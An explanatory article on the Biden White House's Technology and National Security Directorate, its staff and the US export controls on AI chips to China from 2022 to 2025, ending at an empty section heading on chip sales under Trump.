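# The Technology and National Security Directorate of the Biden White House

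## What was the directorate, and who worked in it?

The Technology and National Security Directorate was an office of the National Security Council (NSC) staff, the White House staff who advise the US president on security and coordinate government departments. President Biden's team set it up in early 2021 to coordinate policy on technology competition with China. Tarun Chhabra, a lawyer who had worked at the Pentagon and on President Obama's NSC staff, was its first senior director. He and his colleagues pressed for the export controls (rules against sending listed items or technology abroad without a government licence) that cut China off from the most advanced AI chips in October 2022. They also worked on the National Security Memorandum on AI that Biden issued in 2024. The Trump administration dismissed Chhabra's successor in April 2025 and later closed the office.

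Most of what outsiders know about how the directorate worked comes from people who took part. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who wrote the fullest account for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), interviewed thirty-three former Biden officials and warn that the interviews may contain "self-aggrandizements". Reporters for The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials of the Biden and both Trump administrations, many anonymously.

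### What the NSC staff can and cannot do

Congress created the NSC in 1947 as a council of senior officials under the president. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The National Security Council* (2022) that people now use the name for three things: the council itself, the staff who support it, and the process by which the White House settles questions between departments. The staff averaged about 50 people in the early 1990s and numbered 300 to 400 by 2022. Some are permanent White House employees, and others are detailees, who are on temporary loan from a department. Garrett Berntsen, for example, came to the directorate on loan from the State Department, where he was deputy chief data officer, as Grace Dille reported for MeriTalk.

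The staff work in offices called directorates, each under a senior director. A senior director can write a policy paper, call department officials into a meeting, chair it and push for a decision, but cannot issue a regulation or refuse a company a licence. Those powers belong to the departments. For chips, they belong to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls on civilian and dual-use goods. A senior director who wants a rule therefore has to persuade the department that writes it or get someone more senior to settle the matter.

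This happens through the interagency process. Biden's memorandum of 4 February 2021 set up Interagency Policy Committees, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biden Aims for "Highest Standards of Transparency"*. NSC staff chair these committees, and assistant secretaries from the departments attend. Above them is the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' deputy heads, and then the Principals Committee, where the national security adviser convenes the heads of the departments concerned. The president has the final say. Biden's memorandum also named the Commerce Secretary among those who take part in the council's work. Akin's *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities* contrasts this with Trump's 2025 version, which does not mention the post.

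The chip controls followed this path. According to the Carnegie account, the directorate set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, the Principals Committee approved it by the summer of 2021, and BIS published the first rule in October 2022. Ben Buchanan, who worked on the policy, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he arrived thinking that somebody, perhaps the president, makes a decision and then it happens. When he made a point in one meeting, a colleague congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on working out the theory and told him they were there to discuss the practice.

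Critics have long complained that the NSC staff has grown too large and that fairly junior people there micromanage the departments. The Congressional Research Service sets out both this complaint and the opposing view, that the departments coordinate badly by themselves and the White House has to do it for them. The case for a technology directorate rested on the opposing view.

### A new office among older ones

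Before 2021, no single NSC office covered emerging technology, according to Brendan McCord and Zoe Weinberg's Brookings paper *How the NSC can better tackle emerging technology threats*. They found that the subject was split between the Cyber Directorate and other offices, often Defense Policy or Strategic Planning, and that there was no coherent strategy as a result. The paper, written as the Biden administration took office and based on interviews with more than 25 people, proposed a dedicated directorate. Some of its staff would be "dual-hatted", meaning they would hold posts in two White House offices and report to both. The second office would be either the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, or the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy. McCord and Weinberg thought the economic link would be especially useful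 for export controls, because it would keep security concerns from crowding out everything else.

The administration adopted the first half of that design. According to the Carnegie account, the directorate's staff also held posts at OSTP, while the tie to the National Economic Council belonged to a different office, the International Economics Directorate under Peter Harrell. The economic case against a control therefore had to come mostly from outside the technology directorate, from Harrell's team or from the Treasury and Commerce Departments. A former OSTP official told Statecraft that OSTP tends to be the NSC's "little brother" on technology, with fewer staff and less power.

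Chhabra's office was formally responsible for technology competition with China, and Harrell's for economic sanctions, forums such as the G7 and G20, and the screening of foreign investment through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. In practice their work overlapped. According to his profile at the Council on Foreign Relations, *Chris McGuire*, Chhabra's deputy Chris McGuire worked on investment screening as well as all semiconductor export controls. Chhabra's own biography includes controls on both inbound and outbound investment. These are the men's own descriptions of their jobs, but they agree with each other, and the Carnegie account describes the two teams looking together for weak points in China's chip supply.

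Anne Neuberger's office is easy to confuse with the directorate because their names are similar. Neuberger was deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. Biden's transition team created the post in January 2021 and announced it in *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members*, a release archived by the American Presidency Project. She had previously run cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service. At the White House she led, among other things, a 71-country effort against cyber threats and money laundering through cryptocurrency. Chhabra was responsible for chips and the AI contest with China.

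Quantum computing fell under both Chhabra and Neuberger. One of Chhabra's directors had quantum technology in his portfolio, and Neuberger had worked at the NSA on encryption that a quantum computer could not break. In May 2022 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 10, which aimed to keep the US lead in quantum computing and to move government systems to such encryption, as far as feasible by 2035. The departments carried out the encryption work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, led on standards, and the NSA led on the most sensitive government systems.

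Work with allies was shared in much the same way. Chhabra "spearheaded" technology diplomacy with India, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, in the words of the Aspen Security Forum's profile *Tarun Chhabra*. The formal leads were more senior:

- **India.** The two national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, headed the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology.
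- **The EU.** Three cabinet members (the Secretaries of State and Commerce and the Trade Representative) co-chaired the Trade and Technology Council for the United States.
- **The Quad** (the United States, Australia, India and Japan). Kurt Campbell, the NSC's Indo-Pacific coordinator, personally persuaded Biden to make the group a priority, according to the Carnegie account. It had a working group on technology.
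- **AUKUS** (Australia, Britain and the United States). The three defence ministries ran the joint work on AI, quantum and undersea systems.

### Chhabra and his colleagues

Chhabra wrote speeches for the Secretary of Defense from 2013 to 2015, then spent two years on the NSC staff as director for strategic planning and for human rights, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*. From 2017 he ran a project on international order at the Brookings Institution, where he and Rush Doshi, later an NSC director for China, also led a study of China's growing global influence. In 2019 he moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

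Alliances were a recurring theme in his writing of those years. *Agile Alliances*, a February 2020 report he co-wrote, argued that the United States must work with allies and partners to shape the course of AI, promote liberal democratic values and guard against authoritarian uses of the technology, according to CSET's profile *Tarun Chhabra*. A second report that September, which Axios recommended in *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy*, called for a national centre to analyse science and technology using open sources.

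Chhabra entered the White House as special assistant to the president and senior director. By September 2024, when the Belfer Center hosted *A Conversation with Tarun Chhabra* at Harvard, he had risen one rank to deputy assistant to the president and was coordinator for technology and national security. He is now head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra*.

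Jason Matheny was the first coordinator. He had directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm from 2015 to 2018 and then founded CSET. In March 2021 he became NSC coordinator for technology and national security, deputy assistant to the president, and deputy director for national security at OSTP, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). He left in 2022, and the research institution RAND (2022) announced his appointment as its president, effective 5 July.

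McGuire, a career official, was the directorate's deputy senior director from 2022 to 2024. He had been the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian nuclear arms control and had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He is now at the Council on Foreign Relations.

Saif Khan, a physicist by training and then a technology lawyer, came from CSET in 2021 and was a director in the office for semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. He also advised the House select committee on China, set up in January 2023, and served as the Commerce Secretary's counselor for critical and emerging technologies, according to the profile *Saif Khan* from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank where he now works. He had helped design the chip controls before he joined the Commerce Department, which writes them.

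Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had also written for CSET, stayed in the White House for all four years. He was a director in Chhabra's office and later White House special advisor for AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. Later in his time there, he worked with the chief of staff's office and the domestic policy side. He now teaches at Johns Hopkins University. He named Chhabra, McGuire, Khan, Teddy Collins and himself as the members of the small group of 2021, and credited Sullivan with giving them "a lot of rope" when few senior people cared about AI.

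The directorate later brought in people from federal departments. Nikita Lalwani, a director in 2024 and 2025, had worked in the Commerce Department office that subsidizes chip factories, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nikita Lalwani*.

### CSET, the AI commission and the charge of a closed circle

Two institutions supplied most of the early team. CSET opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has also funded much research on the risks of advanced AI. Congress created the other institution, the National Security Commission on AI, in 2018 to study how the technology would affect national security. The commission's 2021 report, which ran to some 750 pages, recommended export controls on China. Matheny was CSET's founding director and a member of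 the commission, according to his biography from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory. McGuire was the commission's director of research. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China that these were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through the policy.

The criticism is that a handful of people who knew one another, several of them from a think tank with one dominant donor, wrote the proposals and then took the government jobs in which they judged them. They also brought the evidence. The Carnegie account relies on research from CSET and the commission to answer sceptics who expected China simply to build its own chips. Buchanan said the best counterargument to the controls was one he "never heard" in office, that the US government lacked the capacity to enforce them. He rejects the argument, but a more mixed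 group might have raised it.

Several facts count against this view. The proposals were public before their authors took office, so anyone could criticize them. Officials in the first Trump administration, who did not belong to this circle, had already used the main legal tool against the Chinese company Huawei. McGuire says their example showed him that controls on chips were possible. The directorate also could not act alone. Treasury officials and chipmakers opposed the policy, and Biden had to decide. Buchanan thinks it "fair that there should be a gauntlet to run" before the government cuts a country off from such a technology.

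This reply is a good answer to the suspicion that a private network captured the decision, but a weaker answer to the narrower worry about evidence. Treasury and industry could dispute the directorate's conclusions and still have no technical studies comparable to CSET's.

### Feith's dismissal and the end of the office

Trump kept the directorate at first and appointed David Feith, a State Department official in Trump's first term, to lead it. In early April 2025 the activist Laura Loomer met Trump in the Oval Office and argued that several staff members were not committed enough to his agenda, as The Hill reported in *National Security Council staffers fired in wake of Trump meeting*. Within days the White House fired Feith, two other senior officials and several lower-ranking aides, according to Fortune (2025). No report ties Feith's dismissal to export controls or to anything else in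 his portfolio.

The rest of the NSC staff shrank soon afterwards. According to Lawfare, Trump removed the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and his deputy on 1 May, and dozens of career staff also went, leaving some senior directors with no staff. Later that month, Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio set out to cut the staff of 350 by about half and move many of its powers to the State and Defense Departments, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2025). A White House official told Axios, "We're gutting the Deep State." By September 2025, according to The Wire China, the administration had closed the technology directorate and replaced it with a supply chain security team.

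## How did the directorate bring about the 2022 chip controls on China?

Chhabra and his colleagues entered office with most of the argument for chip controls already worked out. According to The Wire China, they were told as early as the presidential transition to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. They then extended the plan to AI chips. The plan did not become a rule until October 2022.

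### The case for limiting compute

The argument rested on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Models had become more capable as developers trained them with more compute, and the directorate assumed this would continue. If it did, the country with the most advanced chips in the largest numbers would probably have the most capable AI.

A few companies in the United States and friendly countries dominated the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands account for nearly 90 per cent of world sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, according to Gregory Allen's CSIS essay *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. Allen estimated that Chinese equipment makers were more than fifteen years behind the best American ones.

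Much of the evidence came from CSET and the AI commission. Allen recounts that CSET researchers reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. According to the Carnegie Endowment, research from the two bodies also suggested that China would find it very hard to replace those chips, mainly because it lacked the expertise to build chipmaking machines. A ban on chips alone would have left China free to buy foreign machines and make its own chips, so the plan had to cover both chips and machines.

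The last step concerned timing. Officials told the Carnegie researchers that small actions at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later. Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese developers start with equal compute, and that the Americans triple theirs every year while controls hold the Chinese to a doubling. After one year the Americans would have one and a half times as much, and after five years more than seven times as much. But a lead in compute matters less if extra compute stops producing better models, or if Chinese developers learn to get more from each chip.

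According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials also saw the restrictions as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Chhabra still thought in these terms after leaving government. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, he expected "transformative capabilities over the next three years". He advised discounting such forecasts, but argued that even a 60 or 70 per cent chance should change national strategy. By then he had an interest in making this case, because he worked for Anthropic, which campaigns for export controls.

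Chhabra also conceded in that interview that the most familiar public argument for the controls was weak. This argument was that the same chips go into computers that simulate nuclear explosions or help design weapons. That was true, Chhabra said, but such computers need too few chips for export controls to affect them much. The directorate was thinking largely about language models in 2022, but this was before ChatGPT, and people found the weapons argument easier to grasp. The case for cutting off a whole country therefore depended on a forecast about AI that few people outside the directorate shared at the time.

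### From two generations ahead to the largest possible lead

Three weeks before the rule came out, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan announced the principle behind it. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) described the old policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said the United States must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

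Under the old standard, which officials called "n minus 2", a rival could buy chips two generations behind the newest, so the limit rose whenever a new generation appeared. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that this idea became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major enemy preparing to fight it. He said the Western allies had never meant to guarantee Moscow chips two generations old during the Cold War.

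AI gave the directorate a technical reason to drop the standard. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, so they can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Four older chips can do roughly the work of one that is four times as fast, if they exchange data quickly enough. This costs more in hardware and electricity, but according to the Carnegie account, most people expected China to get around limits of energy and cost. A two-generation lag would then make Chinese AI more expensive without making it less capable.

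Sullivan called the overall approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict barriers around a few critical technologies, with ordinary trade continuing outside them. Biden similarly told his team to "use a scalpel", according to The Wire China. He told them to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition more broadly.

The slogan did not specify how big the yard should be. One former senior official complained to the Carnegie researchers that it meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration". A Treasury official arguing for a narrow rule and a member of the directorate arguing for a strict one could both cite it.

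The Cold War record suggests that narrow export controls tend to widen. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, describes how officials set out to block only military technology. They found this difficult because computers and machine tools had both civilian and military uses, and by the 1970s the Pentagon wanted to control industrial know-how as well as finished products. The Biden administration faced the same difficulty from the start. It restricted sales to all of China on the grounds that nobody could reliably separate civilian buyers from military ones, and that reasoning applies to many technologies besides chips.

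### The dispute with Treasury and Commerce

The directorate had a first plan for the controls by late 2021, a few months after its strategy paper. The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go and whether the controls would work. According to the Carnegie Endowment's account, the NSC staff, the Pentagon and the State and Energy Departments were on one side, and the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were on the other, with the Treasury the most vocal.

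Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Their officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They argued that the United States would have leverage in any negotiation over AI as long as Chinese AI ran on American chips. If Washington cut off the supply, they believed, Beijing would put more effort into its own chip industry, and the United States might face an equally capable rival that no longer needed American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward the same view.

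The directorate replied that Beijing had already decided to end its dependence. CSIS points out that China announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014 and made replacing imports a formal goal the following year. Chhabra thought the first Trump administration's actions against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei then removed any remaining doubt in Beijing. He challenged his ChinaTalk host to name any sector in which keeping China "addicted" to American technology had worked. He said China usually bought a product until it could make it, pushed out the American supplier and then went after the world market. Meanwhile, American chips would be helping the Chinese military.

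This is a good answer to the claim that dependence would last, but it is less convincing on speed, because an existing plan can still move faster. Steinfeld argues in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that the controls gave China's government and companies a stronger reason to invest in their own technology, possibly in directions that Washington cannot control. A Chinese AI company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to buy a worse domestic chip, and a ban sends it to domestic suppliers. The directorate's answer was to limit equipment as well, because new customers are of little use to a chipmaker that cannot buy the machines it needs to supply them.

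Chhabra's position in 2025 was close to the Treasury's in one respect, since he saw almost no chance of stopping China from building its own chip industry. He asked what the United States should do until then. The main disagreement was over how much a delay is worth. It is worth a great deal if AI changes the balance of power before China catches up, but otherwise the United States has given up sales and leverage for a temporary lead.

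Chipmakers opposed the plan too. One NSC official, speaking to the Carnegie researchers, called Nvidia's lobbying a "scorched-earth campaign". The two main accounts disagree about the equipment makers. The Carnegie account describes them as generally more supportive than the chipmakers, while The Wire China reports that the three largest American equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, sent Congress and federal agencies many letters opposing the restrictions. A person familiar with the companies' talks with the administration told The Wire China that they cooperated enough to persuade officials to keep the rules narrow, and so kept much of their business in China.

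Several former officials credit Chhabra with bringing the departments together, but Biden made the decision. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Biden sided with the NSC staff because he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives.

### Why did the rule take until October 2022?

The two accounts differ on when Biden decided and what delayed the controls. According to Carnegie, high-level deliberation delayed the plan from late 2021 until October 2022, and the dispute and the lobbying slowed the final decision. According to The Wire China, Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and slow negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands delayed them.

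Both could be true, since a president can approve a policy in principle while departments go on arguing about the details. One anecdote suggests the decision came early. At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border, Sullivan reportedly asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. He meant the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Washington applied the rule to Russia in February 2022 and to China's AI and supercomputer industry eight months later. By September 2022 Sullivan was citing the Russian case as proof that export controls could weaken an enemy's forces as well as deny it technology.

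Two events in 2022 then hastened the rule. Nvidia was preparing full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large naval and air exercises around the island. One official told the Carnegie researchers that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". A former official told The Wire China that the controls were already well under way and were not a response to the exercises, but that the exercises made them more urgent.

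On 26 August the administration told Nvidia in a private letter that the company now needed a licence to sell the H100 and an older chip, the A100, to China and Russia. The public rule followed on 7 October.

### What the October 2022 rule said

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages over two weeks. The bureau did not ask for comments beforehand, saying it urgently needed to counter China's actions.

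| Part of the rule | What needed a licence | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Certain machines that deposit thin layers of metal on chips; any item under US export rules that the seller knows will help make chips at an advanced Chinese plant; parts for China's own equipment makers | 7 October 2022 |
| US persons | Help from Americans and American companies to advanced Chinese chip plants, even with foreign goods | 12 October 2022 |
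| AI chips and supercomputers | Chips above two thresholds, computers containing them, and items for Chinese supercomputers | 21 October 2022 |
| 28 Chinese organizations already on a US blacklist | Many foreign-made goods, including chips, that depend on US technology | 21 October 2022 |

BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial. It would consider applications for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries case by case.

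A chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. The second threshold was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. This singled out chips that work well in large clusters.

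Nvidia's A100, for example, met both thresholds and so needed a licence. Nvidia advertises 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second for it, and 312 × 16 is 4,992, just over the first threshold. The rule doesn't count the doubled figure Nvidia also advertises for calculations that skip zeros. The A100's link to other chips carries 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second threshold. A chip with the same speed and a slightly slower link did not need a licence, and Nvidia soon designed modified chips for Chinese customers.

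Fixed thresholds like these depart from the sliding scale. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), the BIS official's briefing on the rule, describes it as covering only "the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today". Unless BIS raises the limits, the chips China is permitted to buy will fall further behind with each new generation of American chips.

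The rule required sellers to get a licence before sending anything covered by US export rules, including ordinary spare parts, to certain chip plants in China. These were plants that made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometres or better, or flash memory with at least 128 layers.

The limits on US persons reached further because they applied to people as well as goods. An American engineer could no longer service a foreign machine in an advanced Chinese plant without a licence. BIS based this on a 2018 law that lets it restrict Americans' support for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. It reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons, and that China's mixing of civilian and military industry made it hard to know where the chips would end up. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra's team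 "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go" in using existing law.

The foreign direct product rule closed the most obvious way round the ban on chips, which was for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, make it outside the United States. TSMC's plants use American equipment and software, and under the new rule a chip from such a plant needed a US licence if it met the two thresholds and was bound for China. The first Trump administration had used the same kind of rule in 2020 against one company, Huawei, as Steinfeld recounts, but the Biden administration applied it to all of China. Chinese designers even needed a US licence to send certain chip designs out of China for manufacture.

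Kendler presented the measures as narrow, with the least possible effect on commerce. Steinfeld says they were effectively an embargo on the technology for making advanced chips. Both descriptions are fair because the rule covered a small part of the chip trade and blocked that part almost completely.

### The Netherlands and Japan

The rule needed help from the Dutch and Japanese governments to be fully effective. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron also make advanced chipmaking equipment, and China could replace some American machines with theirs. The United States had negotiated with both governments for months, but both were reluctant.

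The usual forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, offered little help. Its 42 member countries agree on lists of sensitive exports, but each decides what to license, and Russia, a member, has obstructed updates to the lists, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. BIS planned to propose its new equipment limits there in 2023, but the White House also dealt directly with the Dutch and the Japanese.

The administration decided not to wait for its allies. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said that month that the United States was "willing to go this alone as a down payment", to show its allies that it would bear costs too. Chhabra made a similar point to ChinaTalk, saying that a presidential decision shows allies that the United States is serious and that he had seen this work repeatedly in office. American equipment makers bore much of the risk, since they could lose sales to foreign rivals whose governments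 had not yet restricted them.

The talks did speed up. In January 2023 Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, the government's guest house, and gave them a picture of three arrows stitched together, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. The Wire China reports that by the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow the American lead. They announced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in March.

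Even after the agreement, the three governments differed over which machines to restrict, which Chinese companies to cut off and whether their citizens could service equipment in China. The American rules were stricter on all three points. The Dutch and the Japanese later tightened their controls, though by less than Washington wanted. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that his government could accept the lost sales but "cannot accept conflict with the United States". Servicing mattered because advanced machines need regular maintenance. A Chinese plant could keep using equipment it had bought before the controls as long as foreign engineers maintained it. In September 2025 Chhabra still listed servicing and components as the next things to restrict.

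## How were the controls extended, and did they work?

Nvidia found a way around the October 2022 rule within weeks. The rule required a licence only for chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange. The A800, announced that November, calculates as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 is a similar version of the H100. The slower link hampers training on thousands of chips, but good engineers can arrange the work so that the chips spend less time idle. Chinese companies could buy both models legally for about a year.

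The limits on equipment had a gap as well. On 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The processor was much more advanced than the 16- or 14-nanometre limit in the 2022 rule. SMIC made it with older lithography machines from ASML by exposing the finest layers several times, which is slow and ruins more chips. The Dutch government did not require export licences for the best of these machines until that September.

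### The October 2023 rule and the H20

Seven weeks after the phone went on sale, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a new test for chips. It dropped link speed, kept the 2022 processing score under the name "total processing performance", and added performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could divide one large processor into several small ones, each under the threshold, and wire them together.

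A data-centre chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. BIS added a lower band for weaker chips that a rich buyer could still use in bulk. The band covered scores from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and scores of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship these chips to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

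| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Restricted by the 2022 test? | Restricted by the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits, and the chip fell outside even the lower band. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368 (148 × 16), just below the threshold of 2,400. Dividing that score by the chip's area, about 814 square millimetres, gives 2.9, just below the threshold of 3.2.

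The H20 was also more useful than you would expect from its score, because it was good for running large models, though poor for training them. When a model writes text, the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than calculating speed. The 2023 test set no limit on memory, and the H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second, more than the original H100, although it calculates at less than a sixth of the H100's speed.

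The thresholds followed a months-long dispute. One former official told The Wire China that the Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but that the other three agencies and the White House rejected this. Raimondo did support the rule's wider geographical reach, under which BIS required licences for dozens more countries and for the overseas branches of companies headquartered in China. Kendler, the BIS official who had presented the 2022 rule, told The Wire China that drawing the line was "a fraught process" and that new information forced constant updates.

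### Investment, memory and chipmaking tools

In an August 2023 executive order, Biden also directed the Treasury to restrict US investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI, on the grounds that investors bring contacts and expertise as well as capital. The Treasury's rules, which forbid some deals and require investors to report others, took effect in January 2025.

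In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, which the 2023 test did not take into account. This stacked memory sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it, and Huawei needs it for its own AI chips. The rule did not affect memory already mounted in a permitted chip such as the H20.

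The same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organizations to the US blacklist, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS also extended the controls to tools made abroad with US technology, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. It said China was paying for new domestic toolmakers and building extra plants to get around the earlier limits. The package came late, after Chinese companies had been stockpiling high-bandwidth memory for months.

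### Microsoft, G42 and the AI diffusion rule

By then officials were also worried about chips in third countries. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and the company had done business with Huawei. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and the two companies gave security assurances to the U.S. and UAE governments.

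Even so, Chinese customers might rent the chips over the internet, or a spy might copy the weights of a model stored in Abu Dhabi. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that a later phase could include sending weights to the Emirates, and no US export control yet covered them specifically. American officials had worked out these terms for a single deal, and other governments wanted chips too.

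BIS published a general answer on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The AI diffusion rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country:

- **Eighteen close allies**, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy without a limit.
- **Most other countries**, including the Emirates, India, Israel and Poland, each got an allocation of 790 million points of total processing performance up to the end of 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so this is roughly 50,000 of them.
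- **China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes** remained cut off.

Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, did not count against the allocation. Companies could also apply for authorization to build data centres beyond the allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists the conditions, which include meeting a demanding federal standard for data security and checking owners, staff and suppliers. Companies from the United States and the eighteen allies got the most generous authorization, but had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in those countries.

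The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights, which applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) times the number of text fragments in the training data. By this estimate, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold.

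Open models, whose developers publish the weights, were exempt at any size. A licence requirement can do little to restrict a model that anyone can download, and BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones. The control could therefore delay the spread of a leading company's closed model only until somebody published an equally good open one.

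### The objections and the rescission

Nvidia had fought the earlier rules mostly in private, but it attacked this one in public. Ned Finkle, a vice president, called it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the rule insulted friendly countries and would push them towards Huawei. He thought the danger of smuggling was exaggerated, because the newest chips come in racks that weigh about two tons and are easy for an inspector to count.

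Defenders replied that Huawei had few chips to offer because it could not meet demand even in China. They also thought the limits were generous, since few countries wanted 50,000 of the best chips, and those that did would have a reason to accept American security terms. They could add that counting racks shows where the chips are but not who is using them. Later events have supported this last point the most. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the US government was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. These arguments were a weaker answer to India and Israel, which objected to being placed in the second group as well as to the number of chips.

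BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before companies had to start complying, so nobody found out which side was right. It told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That same week Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the US and UAE governments announced a vast AI campus that G42 would build.

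The older controls stayed in force. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with its headquarters or a parent in China still needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever the company is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). This requirement comes from the October 2023 rule.

### Chip sales to China under Trump

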